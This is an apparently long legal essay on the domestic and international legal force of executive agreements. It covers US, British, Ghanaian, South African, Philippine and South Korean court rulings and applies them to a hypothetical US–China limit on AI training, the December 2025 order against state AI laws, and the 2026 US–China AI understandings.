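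*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) concerned a claims settlement that was not tied to recognizing a foreign government. Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage in 1979, and President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iranian assets. To free the hostages, he agreed in January 1981 to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that was owed about $3.4 million for work on an Iranian nuclear project, objected. The Supreme Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) let the president cancel the firm's hold on Iranian assets. It found no statute that let him suspend the firm's lawsuit, but upheld the suspension because presidents had settled such claims for many years and Congress had accepted the practice. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, repeatedly stressed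 that the decision covered only this dispute.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a state law that no agreement expressly forbade. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and heirs claim unpaid benefits. Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims, and had promised to urge American courts and states to respect that arrangement. The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law conflicted with this foreign policy. It reasoned that the law weakened the president's bargaining position by compelling insurers to act when he had chosen to negotiate. Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that judges should not displace a state law for conflicting with foreign policy of this kind unless the agreement says so. The majority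 relied heavily on the history of claims settlement and also found California's interest weak, so the ruling does not show that presidential foreign policy always overrides state law.

### Limits on the president acting alone

The standard framework for presidential power comes from a domestic case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him six to three, because no statute authorised the seizure and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947.

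Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence than the Court's own. He placed presidential action in three categories:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has been silent, the president and Congress may share authority, or it may be unclear which of them has it, and much depends on events.
3. If the action goes against Congress's expressed or implied will, the president can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and Congress cannot take away.

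Judges also apply Jackson's categories from *Youngstown* to international agreements, although that case did not concern one. In *Dames & Moore*, for example, the Court relied on them when it treated Congress's long acceptance of claims settlements as a form of permission.

A smaller case, *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953), applied similar reasoning to an agreement with Canada. In 1948, Canada had promised the United States to allow exports of seed potatoes only if importers agreed not to sell them for eating. Guy W. Capps, a company that had bought Canadian seed potatoes, sold them to a grocery chain, and the federal government sued. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the agreement because Congress has power over foreign commerce and had already set out a procedure for restricting farm imports, which the president had not followed. The Supreme Court affirmed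 the result in 1955 on another ground, without ruling on the agreement. The Fourth Circuit's decision therefore binds only courts in its region, though most lawyers accept its point that a president cannot use a deal with a foreign government to get around a statute.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that even a treaty may not give a president power over a state. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and in 2005 George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the United States had an international obligation, but that the treaties were not self-executing and a presidential memorandum could not turn them into domestic law, and Texas executed Medellín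 that August. John Roberts wrote that the earlier claims cases were a narrow group based on long practice, and that this practice did not extend to ordering a state to reopen a criminal case.

The courts have been less willing to control how presidents leave agreements. In December 1978, Carter gave notice that he would end the US defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other legislators sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices called it a political question, and Lewis Powell thought it premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. The Court never decided whether Carter needed approval. In practice, a lawsuit by a few members of Congress is unlikely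 to stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty.

### The emergency tariffs and the deals built on them

In 2025, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on nearly every country, then negotiated agreements in which other governments offered concessions for lower rates. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. The statute lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. He also reasoned that when Congress delegates its tariff power, it refers to duties explicitly and sets limits on them.

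The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an old or general statute grants an enormous power. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it as well as the text, while Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The government had cited *Dames & Moore* in support of the tariffs, but Roberts answered that the earlier decision was "exceedingly narrow".

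The Court did not rule on any of the trade deals, although the government had told it that agreements reached in reliance on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court Clipped Trump's Tariff Powers and Opened New Trade Battle* explains that the decision applied to every tariff imposed under IEEPA, and that Trump ordered an end to their collection the same day. According to Inside Retail's *What does the Supreme Court ruling mean for Trump's tariffs*, within hours he imposed a new 10 per cent tariff on all imports, then raised it to 15 per cent, while insisting that deals with nearly 20 countries should stand. He used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps such a tariff at 15 per cent and 150 days unless Congress extends it.

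The Washington Times (2026) reported that trading partners were demanding clarity and wondering whether they could now get better terms. Many had agreed deals in principle but not fully ratified them. According to The New York Sun's *Nations Jockey for Better Trade Position Following Supreme Court Ruling*, the president's trade representative answered that the negotiations had rested on other authority. IELP Blog's *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* (2026) finds some support for this, because the administration had kept its claimed authority to negotiate separate from its authority to impose the tariffs, apparently expecting that the deals might outlast the tariffs. It also notes remaining doubts about the deals' statutory basis.

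The separation helps explain how the deals could formally remain in place. But authority to negotiate a bargain does not include the power to carry it out. A partner that had made concessions to avoid a higher tariff rate now knew that the president could not lawfully have charged that rate under IEEPA. A president who offered China a limit on AI training would likewise need to check first which law would let him deliver it.

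### A hypothetical limit on large training runs

A training run is the process of setting a model's weights by passing large amounts of data through it. Suppose a US president and China's leader agree that each country will ban training runs of more than 10^28 computing operations in its territory. That limit is a hundred times the general threshold above which Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report their runs. The text states that the agreement is binding under international law, and the president signs it as a sole executive agreement.

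#### Federal agencies

The president could do most of what the agreement requires inside the executive branch. He could order the Defense Department and the Energy Department, which runs some of the country's largest supercomputers, not to exceed the limit. Officials would have to obey as long as the order complied with the statutes governing their agencies. If Congress had funded a specific larger run, the president could not cancel it on his own, because the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts his power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated.

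The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, could also restrict the president. It bars action under any Act of Congress if that action would oblige the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. A limit on chatbots would hardly qualify, but opponents could argue that a limit covering the Defense Department's own models does. If a court accepted that argument, the president would be acting against Congress's will, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

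#### Private developers

The agreement on its own would not bind a private developer. It would create no offence or penalty, and the president would need a statute to create them, because *Youngstown* is strong authority against doing so by order. The claims cases do not help the president much, because a company's plan to train a model next year is not a legal claim against a foreign government.

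The president would most likely use IEEPA. It lets him "prevent or prohibit" transactions, as well as "regulate" them, when a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved, and a ban fits those words better than a tariff did. But the emergency must concern a threat that comes largely from abroad. If an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas, the government would also have to identify a foreign interest in the property, such as an overseas investor's. The government could argue that the threat is a race with China, which the agreement would slow. The developer would reply that its own computers are neither foreign property nor a foreign threat.

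The votes in *Learning Resources* do not settle who would win. A ban on the largest training runs would affect billions of dollars of investment, so the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine might require clearer authorization from Congress. The three dissenters favoured an exception to that doctrine for foreign affairs, which would help the president. The developer would probably still have the better case, because the president would have to find a foreign interest, which IEEPA's text requires whether or not the doctrine applies.

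Other statutes fit less well. Biden used the Defense Production Act for his reporting requirement, but that law mainly lets the government give its own orders priority, direct scarce supplies and gather information on industry. Export controls restrict what goes abroad or to foreign users, and do not obviously cover an American company training a model at home for American customers. Without new legislation, the president might have to ask developers to accept the limit voluntarily.

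#### State AI laws

Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. Many state AI laws would not conflict with the agreement. For example, a developer could obey the limit and also undergo an outside audit under Illinois law. The clearest conflict would arise if a state required developers to publish training-run details that the two governments had agreed to keep confidential.

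A state that set a lower limit would present a closer question. Developers could comply with both limits by staying under the lower one, but the government could cite *Garamendi* and argue that the stricter state rule would let China get a restriction the president wanted to trade without conceding anything in return. The state would answer that protecting its residents from dangerous products is ordinary state business, unlike California's attempt to address wartime insurance in Europe, and that *Medellín* confined the earlier cases to claims settlement. The state would probably win unless the agreement expressly barred states from going further. Even then, a president acting without Congress would be asking the courts to extend *Garamendi* to a new field.

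### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump has already tried to clear away state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, rests on no foreign agreement, so it tests the domestic half of the problem, which is whether a president can displace state law through his own officials. The full text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not declare any state law void. It gives instructions to several parts of the federal government:

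- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider whether to make grants conditional on a state having no conflicting AI law, or on its signing a binding agreement not to enforce one during the grant.
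- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs".
- Two presidential advisers must draft a bill to preempt conflicting state laws, leaving alone those on child safety and certain other subjects.

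The government presents this as ordinary law enforcement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the task force's targets as laws that are "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful", which implies that the Constitution or an existing federal law would displace them. The order also argues that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups and that some states regulate beyond their borders. On this view, the president is only asking judges to apply existing law and Congress to pass a new one.

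Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports objections to each federal step from Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Butler argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state regulation of AI. He is right about the president's own power, and the request for a bill suggests that the administration knew it needed Congress for a general ban. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. As with the steel mills, a court could treat that vote as evidence against the president, but the attorney general could still argue that a particular state law is unconstitutional.

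The instructions to agencies raise separate problems. An agency can preempt state law only within the powers that Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that Congress has given the FCC power over AI models. Congress must also authorise conditions on federal money. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised the condition.

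The FTC went furthest towards a theory of preemption. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act, which required developers to guard against algorithmic discrimination, would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The FTC (2026) said when announcing the draft that Colorado's law appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output for ideological reasons. EPIC (2026) replied in formal comments that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law could deceive anyone, and that it lacked authority to preempt such laws. The order had set a 90-day deadline, as *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes (Moriarty, 2026), so the draft was more than three months late. By then Colorado's governor had already signed a replacement for the law the draft used as an example. A policy statement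 also lacks the force of a regulation, so a court would have to do little more than consider the FTC's view on preemption carefully.

Colorado was also the main target in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports that xAI relied on free speech and on the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The company objected that the law covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. The Supreme Court had weakened that kind of interstate commerce argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from farms in other states. The Justice Department instead argued that the law violated equal protection. According to CNA's *US Justice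 Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, it claimed that the law made companies guard against unintended discrimination but allowed some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Any administration could have made that claim without the December order or a presidential power to preempt state law.

Colorado replaced the AI law that the administration had singled out before any court decided whether the administration could displace it. On 27 April, a magistrate judge delayed enforcement of the law, but both sides had asked for the delay, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers and, according to EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements. As of late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court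 ruling on the task force's or the FTC's theory as something to watch for. The lawsuits may have helped bring about the replacement, but they were not the only pressure on Colorado's legislators, who already had two drafts of it before them when the judge issued the delay.

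## How other national courts and international courts have ruled

A British minister can make a binding promise to another government without a vote in Parliament, while in Ghana the same promise needs Parliament's approval. International courts pay little attention to such differences in national law. They mostly ask whether the other state had good reason to treat the speaker's word as a commitment by the speaker's country, so a promise can bind a government even if its parliament never approved it.

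### Ministers and Parliament in Britain

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally. These treaties do not change domestic law by themselves. In 1989 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule to the International Tin Council, which Britain and other governments had set up by treaty to steady the price of tin. After the council collapsed, its creditors tried to recover its debts from the member states and lost, partly because Parliament had never made the treaty part of English law. A minister who agreed an international limit on AI training would need an Act of Parliament before the government could fine a developer for exceeding it.

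The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gave Parliament a right to object to treaties. Before ratifying a treaty in the international sense, a minister must normally lay it before both Houses and wait 21 sitting days. If neither House votes against it, the minister may go ahead, so a treaty can be ratified without debate. If the Commons votes against it, the minister can give reasons for continuing and start another 21 days, but the Commons can keep objecting and in principle block the treaty indefinitely. If only the House of Lords objects, the minister can ratify the treaty after explaining why. In January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 against ratifying an asylum treaty with Rwanda until promised safeguards were in place, and the government ratified it three months later.

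The government largely controls the Commons timetable and does not have to provide time for a vote. The procedure also covers only written agreements that are binding under international law, so the Act does not require ministers to show Parliament a memorandum of understanding that they have worded to be non-binding.

In *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that ministers could not use the prerogative to give notice of Britain's departure from the EU after the 2016 referendum. Ministers had argued that their power to make treaties included a power to end them. The majority held that only Parliament could authorise leaving, because an Act of 1972 had made EU law a source of law in Britain and leaving would remove rights that people could enforce in British courts. The dissenters thought that the 1972 Act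 gave effect to EU law only while Britain belonged to the EU, so ministers were free to end the membership. Parliament passed an Act authorising the notice within two months.

*Miller* limits the government's power to leave a treaty mainly where Parliament has written that treaty into domestic law. If Britain joined an AI treaty without passing legislation to implement it, a later government could probably withdraw without Parliament's approval.

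### Rulings that required a parliamentary vote

Ghana's constitution gives its president much less freedom to make international agreements alone. Under Article 75, any "treaty, agreement or convention" that the president makes needs ratification by Parliament, through either an Act or a resolution supported by more than half of all members. In 2016 Ghana took in two Yemeni men whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay for about 14 years. The two governments had recorded the terms in notes verbales, diplomatic notes that are usually less formal than a treaty. Ghana's government did not send the notes to Parliament, and two citizens sued.

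In *Margaret Banful and Henry Nana Boakye vrs The Attorney-General* (2017), Ghana's Supreme Court held by six to one that the agreement was unconstitutional. The government had argued that the notes were administrative and confidential, and had cited the American practice of executive agreements. The judges examined the notes in closed session and decided that Ghana's secrecy law did not cover them. They found that, whatever the notes were called, Ghana had bound itself to receive the men, resettle them and keep them under surveillance for at least two years. They saw no reason to interpret Ghana's constitution by another country's practice. Justice Atuguba dissented, arguing that the executive of any sovereign state has the power to admit foreigners. He added that if the matter was one of security, the constitution gave it to the National Security Council.

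The court gave the government three months to put the agreement to Parliament or return the men, according to Starr FM's *Gitmo 2 in Ghana illegal* (2017). Graphic Online's *Parliament ratifies agreement on two former detainees* reports that Parliament then approved it. The ruling forced the government to defend the deal in public, but it did not change the terms on which Ghana had taken the men.

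A more recent case shows how an executive can weaken such a rule by acting first. In 2025 Ghana agreed to accept West Africans whom the United States was deporting, including some who were not Ghanaian. JURIST's *Does Ghana’s Deportation Deal With the US Breach Constitutional Procedure?* (2025) explains that the government called the deal a memorandum of understanding, not a binding treaty, and did not submit it to Parliament. The article argues that *Banful* applies because Ghana again took on obligations towards another state. Democracy Hub, a civil society group, made the same objection in court. Cofie's *S/Court Orders AG to release Ghana-US Deportation agreement* (2026) reports that in February 2026 five judges unanimously ordered the attorney general to let the group's lawyers inspect the agreement. According to the Global Detention Project's *Ghana* (2026), the lawyers still had no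 access in April. By October 2025 the authorities had reportedly left 42 deportees in neighbouring countries, which a later ruling against the government could not easily undo.

A South African court applied a similar principle to leaving a treaty. In October 2016 the government notified the United Nations that South Africa would withdraw from the International Criminal Court, following a dispute over the government's failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, during a visit. Section 231 of the constitution lets the executive negotiate and sign international agreements, but most of them bind the country only after both houses of Parliament approve them. The section does not mention withdrawal. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of International Relations and Cooperation* (2017), the High Court in Pretoria reasoned that if joining required Parliament's approval, leaving did too,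 and that ministers had to obtain it before giving notice. The court ordered the government to revoke the notice, and the government did so the next month.

Section 231 also has an exception for "technical, administrative or executive" agreements. These take effect without a vote, but ministers must table them in Parliament within a reasonable time. If South Africa and another government agreed to share AI model test results, the agreement might qualify. South African legislators could not block it but would see the text, which the British Act does not guarantee for a non-binding memorandum.

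### Rulings that left the deal to the executive

The Philippine constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of all senators for a treaty, and also bars foreign military bases, troops and facilities unless a treaty allows them. In 2014 the government signed an agreement giving American forces access to Philippine bases and the right to build on them. It treated this as an executive agreement and did not ask for the Senate's consent. Former senator Rene Saguisag and others sued, and the Senate resolved in 2015 that the agreement needed its approval.

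In *Saguisag v. Ochoa* (2016), the Philippine Supreme Court voted ten to four to uphold an executive agreement that gave American forces access and building rights in the country. The majority held that the Senate had already allowed those forces in by consenting to a mutual defence treaty of 1951 and a visiting forces agreement of 1998, so the president could settle the details of their presence without a new vote. The dissenters thought that the access and building rights went well beyond details. On the majority's reasoning, a legislature that approved a broad AI treaty could also be authorising many later executive agreements. It would keep more control if the treaty were tightly drafted.

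South Korea's Constitutional Court considered a less formal agreement, which the Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers announced in December 2015. It concerned the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Japan promised 1 billion yen for a foundation to support survivors, and the ministers said the agreement would resolve the issue "finally and irreversibly". Survivors and relatives complained to the court that their government had bargained away their rights.

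South Korea's Constitutional Court dismissed the survivors' complaint over the agreement in December 2019 without deciding whether the agreement was good or fair. It found that the agreement was political and not a treaty. The ministers had announced it orally at a press conference, neither the cabinet nor the National Assembly had put it through the procedure for treaties, and the two countries' published versions differed in places. The wording was also too vague to create definite rights and duties. The agreement therefore had no legal effect on the survivors' claims and could not have violated their constitutional rights. South Korea's executive avoided review because its promise had so little legal force, so its victory was much smaller than the Philippine government's.

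### The UK's memoranda with AI companies

The British government has signed memoranda with several frontier developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the OpenAI memorandum with Sam Altman. It covers the use of AI in public services, investment in computing infrastructure, and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

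The 2010 Act does not apply to these memoranda, because a company is not a state and the documents are not binding. Parliament therefore had no formal opportunity to object. But ministers cannot use a memorandum to change the law. Exempting OpenAI from data protection rules, for example, would require legislation.

English courts have also been reluctant to hold the government to general promises about how it will use its powers. During the First World War, British officials in Stockholm told the owners of a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave Britain if it arrived with an approved cargo. The government later refused to let it leave. In 1921 a judge rejected the owners' claim for damages, holding that the government could not contract away its freedom to act for the state's welfare. Courts have since become more willing to enforce specific promises. In 1999 the Court of Appeal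 held a health authority to its assurance that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could stay in her nursing home for life. An AI company would need a promise about as definite as hers, and a statement that the two sides will explore opportunities together is much too vague.

*Banful* would not extend to these memoranda even in Ghana, because it concerned obligations towards other countries. Ghana's constitution separately requires Parliament to approve the government's international business transactions. In 2005 the Supreme Court relied on that rule to reject a claim by Faroe Atlantic, a foreign power supplier whose contract Parliament had not approved. The rule probably would not cover a memorandum under which the government bought nothing. The South Korean ruling is a closer match for the British documents, because a court would have trouble finding any right or duty in them to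 review. But a later contract to buy a company's services would create enforceable duties, whatever the memorandum had said.

### Why a state may owe what its parliament never approved

The main code of treaty law is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Three of its articles decide most disputes over a government's authority:

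- Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make treaties by virtue of their office. Anyone else needs "full powers", a document of authorisation, unless the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that they meant to do without one.
- Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.
- Article 46 provides a narrow exception. A state can challenge its own consent if giving it broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance about who may make treaties. The violation must also have been "manifest", meaning that it would have been objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

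*Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002) shows how narrow the exception is. In 1975 the two countries' heads of state signed the Maroua Declaration, which extended their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was invalid because its ruling body at the time, the Supreme Military Council, had never approved it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) agreed that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental. But it held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that other countries may ordinarily assume that a head of state has authority. It added that states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional developments.

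The judges in *Banful* called that last point "untenable". They argued that a government with embassies and modern technology can easily check whether its partner has the constitutional power to make a deal. Kwadam (2025), a Ghanaian judge, objected in *Judicial Insularity at a Diplomatic Cost* that this disregards Articles 27 and 46 and unfairly burdens foreign states. The *Banful* judges had a reasonable point about Article 75, which is short and public. But if foreign governments had to investigate every constitutional limit, a state could sign a deal, take its benefits and later use one of those limits to claim the deal had never been valid. *Banful* settled what Ghanaian law requires of the president, but a domestic court cannot change the rule that an international court would apply to Ghana.

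In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the ICJ likewise held that a memorandum of understanding about maritime claims was a valid treaty, even though Somalia's parliament had rejected it in August 2009. Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's planning minister had signed it earlier that year. The planning minister had carried full powers from his prime minister, the text provided for entry into force on signature, and Kenya had no reason to think that Somalia also needed its parliament's approval. Calling the document a memorandum did not stop it from being a treaty. The ICJ did agree with Somalia that the memorandum's wording did not prevent the court from hearing the boundary dispute.

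In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ considered minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed in 1990 at a meeting in Doha about sending a territorial dispute to the court. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make a binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution such agreements took effect only once enacted as law. The ICJ held that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, and did not merely summarise a discussion. It saw no need to investigate what the minister had intended.

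The United States would find Article 46 hard to use for similar reasons. Since presidents make most international agreements without the Senate's two-thirds vote, another state could rarely tell that a particular agreement plainly required one. If a president signed a binding limit on AI training with China without that vote, the United States could therefore still be obliged to comply.

### Spoken promises and public statements

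The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but Article 3 preserves whatever legal force other agreements have. The leading case on a spoken promise is *Eastern Greenland* (1933), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. In July 1919 Denmark was seeking recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland, while Norway wanted the Arctic archipelago of Spitsbergen. Denmark's envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway over Spitsbergen, and asked for similar treatment over Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied orally that Norway would make no difficulties, and he kept a written note of his answer.

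Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931, and Denmark challenged the occupation before the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1919, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, had told Denmark's envoy that Norway would not obstruct Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway argued that Ihlen lacked the constitutional authority to bind the country. The court held that his statement was binding because he had answered a foreign envoy on his government's behalf, on a question within his department's responsibilities. Norway therefore could not contest Danish sovereignty. The court also relied on Denmark's long exercise of authority over Greenland and on agreements in which Norway had recognised it as Danish.

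The ICJ went further in the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), which Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over its tests in the Pacific. During 1974 the French president and several ministers said publicly that France would hold no more atmospheric tests after that year's series. The ICJ held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to, even if it signs nothing, gets nothing in exchange and no other state accepts the statement. It relied on the defence minister's remarks as well as the president's. It also said that courts should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. Critics doubted that France, which had refused to appear, had ever meant to take on a legal duty.

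In *Congo v. Rwanda* (2006), the ICJ recognised that ministers responsible for technical subjects can sometimes bind their countries within their own fields. Rwanda's justice minister had made a statement about withdrawing reservations to human rights treaties. It did not bind Rwanda to a particular withdrawal, because she had not specified which reservations she meant or exactly when Rwanda would act. A minister with authority to bind the state can therefore still make a statement too indefinite to do so.

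### Two accounts of the September dialogue

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The trade site ChinaTechNews quotes both accounts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be "in November 2026". Both governments said it would cover risks and benefits, and that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

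The difference in names is probably harmless, although it casts doubt on a White House claim, reported by Berkowitz, that the two sides had agreed to use the American term. The difference in dates matters slightly more, because an October meeting would fit only the American wording, and a meeting on 30 November would fit the Chinese wording but might be too late under a strict reading of "by November". The accounts agree on the two main commitments, the dialogue and the channel.

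In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the ICJ said that nothing in international law prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement, and that whether one is depends on its terms and the circumstances. The Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued a communiqué directly to the press without signing or initialling it. The ICJ found that it did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute to court.

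A lawyer could argue that China and the United States accepted at least a duty to set up a channel when they announced that they had "agreed to establish" one. Any duties beyond that would be difficult to identify. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details were to be settled in the coming days. The understanding is better read as a political commitment than a legal one, with a first step that outsiders can check by seeing whether the dialogue meets and the channel opens.

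### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

The promise from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is harder to classify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in a television interview the next day, and it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information and had received no reply by publication.

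*Eastern Greenland* rules out the simplest objection, that a spoken promise cannot bind. Whether this one does depends on how closely it resembles Ihlen's.

| Element | Ihlen's declaration, 1919 | Shenzhen understanding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A foreign minister, speaking for his government | Trump and Xi, on the account of Bessent, who has no automatic authority to make treaties |
| Listener | Denmark's envoy, who had asked for an assurance | Each president, in their meeting; then a television audience |
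| Responsibility for the subject | Foreign relations, Ihlen's own department | Military operations, which both presidents direct |
| Record | Ihlen's own note of his words | No published joint text |
| Content | Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland | Humans would remain involved in military decisions, but "major military actions" has no published definition |
| Exchange | Denmark would not oppose Norway over Spitsbergen | The same restraint from each side |

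The speakers' authority is the strongest element. If Trump and Xi exchanged this promise, each had at least as much authority as Ihlen, and neither would need full powers. Bessent's authority is less certain. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, which might help show that he could speak for the United States on the AI dialogue, but military operations are outside the Treasury's responsibilities. He was also reporting what the two presidents had agreed, so his remarks are better treated as evidence of a promise than as the promise itself.

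The record is much weaker than Ihlen's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage of the Chinese account that contains only Xi's general call for human control of AI. The passage does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", which supports Bessent's claim that they had reached some understanding. Trump did not confirm its terms in the remarks that Frudd quotes. An interpreter's note of the meeting could supply the missing evidence, but neither government has published one.

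Bessent also described the content in two ways, saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. If a commander ordered an attack and an AI system then chose targets that nobody checked, that would satisfy the narrower wording but break the broader one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A human might then be involved in every decision without exercising much judgment.

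A court would also look for an intention to accept a legal duty. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. This statement does not contradict a promise between two countries about their own armed forces, but it makes it harder to infer that he meant to take on a new international obligation. The South Korean ruling supports the same conclusion, since that deal was also announced orally and its published versions did not fully match. That ruling applied South Korea's constitution and would not bind an international court, but the same facts would be relevant there.

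On the public evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is probably a political commitment rather than a legally binding one. A signed record, or matching official statements that each country had accepted the restriction, could change that. If it were binding, the lack of approval by Congress or China's legislature would be a weak defence for breaking it. Even so, a court would be unlikely to hear a dispute over it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one, so a case would normally need both governments' consent.

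## Arguments over democratic legitimacy

A court that upholds a promise has decided only that its maker had the legal power to make it. People who object to the Accord or the US–China understandings often complain instead that nobody asked the public or its representatives.

### Legal authority, democratic consent and public acceptance

A commitment has legal authority if the law allowed its maker to make it. It has democratic consent if the people it affects, or representatives they elected, approved it through a procedure that allowed them to refuse. It has public acceptance if most of the people it affects think it rightful or are willing to tolerate it. Lawyers can usually settle whether a commitment has legal authority, and pollsters can roughly measure public acceptance. Democratic consent is more disputed because people disagree about which procedures count.

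South Korea's 2015 agreement with Japan over the "comfort women" had legal authority as a political understanding, but the National Assembly did not vote on it and many South Koreans rejected it. Both houses of the Dutch parliament did approve an EU agreement with Ukraine in 2015, but 61 per cent of voters opposed it in an advisory referendum the next April, on a turnout of only about a third.

A promise can also have democratic consent without legal authority. Before the 2016 referendum on EU membership, the British government sent every household a leaflet promising to implement whatever voters decided. Voters chose to leave, but the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to begin the departure.

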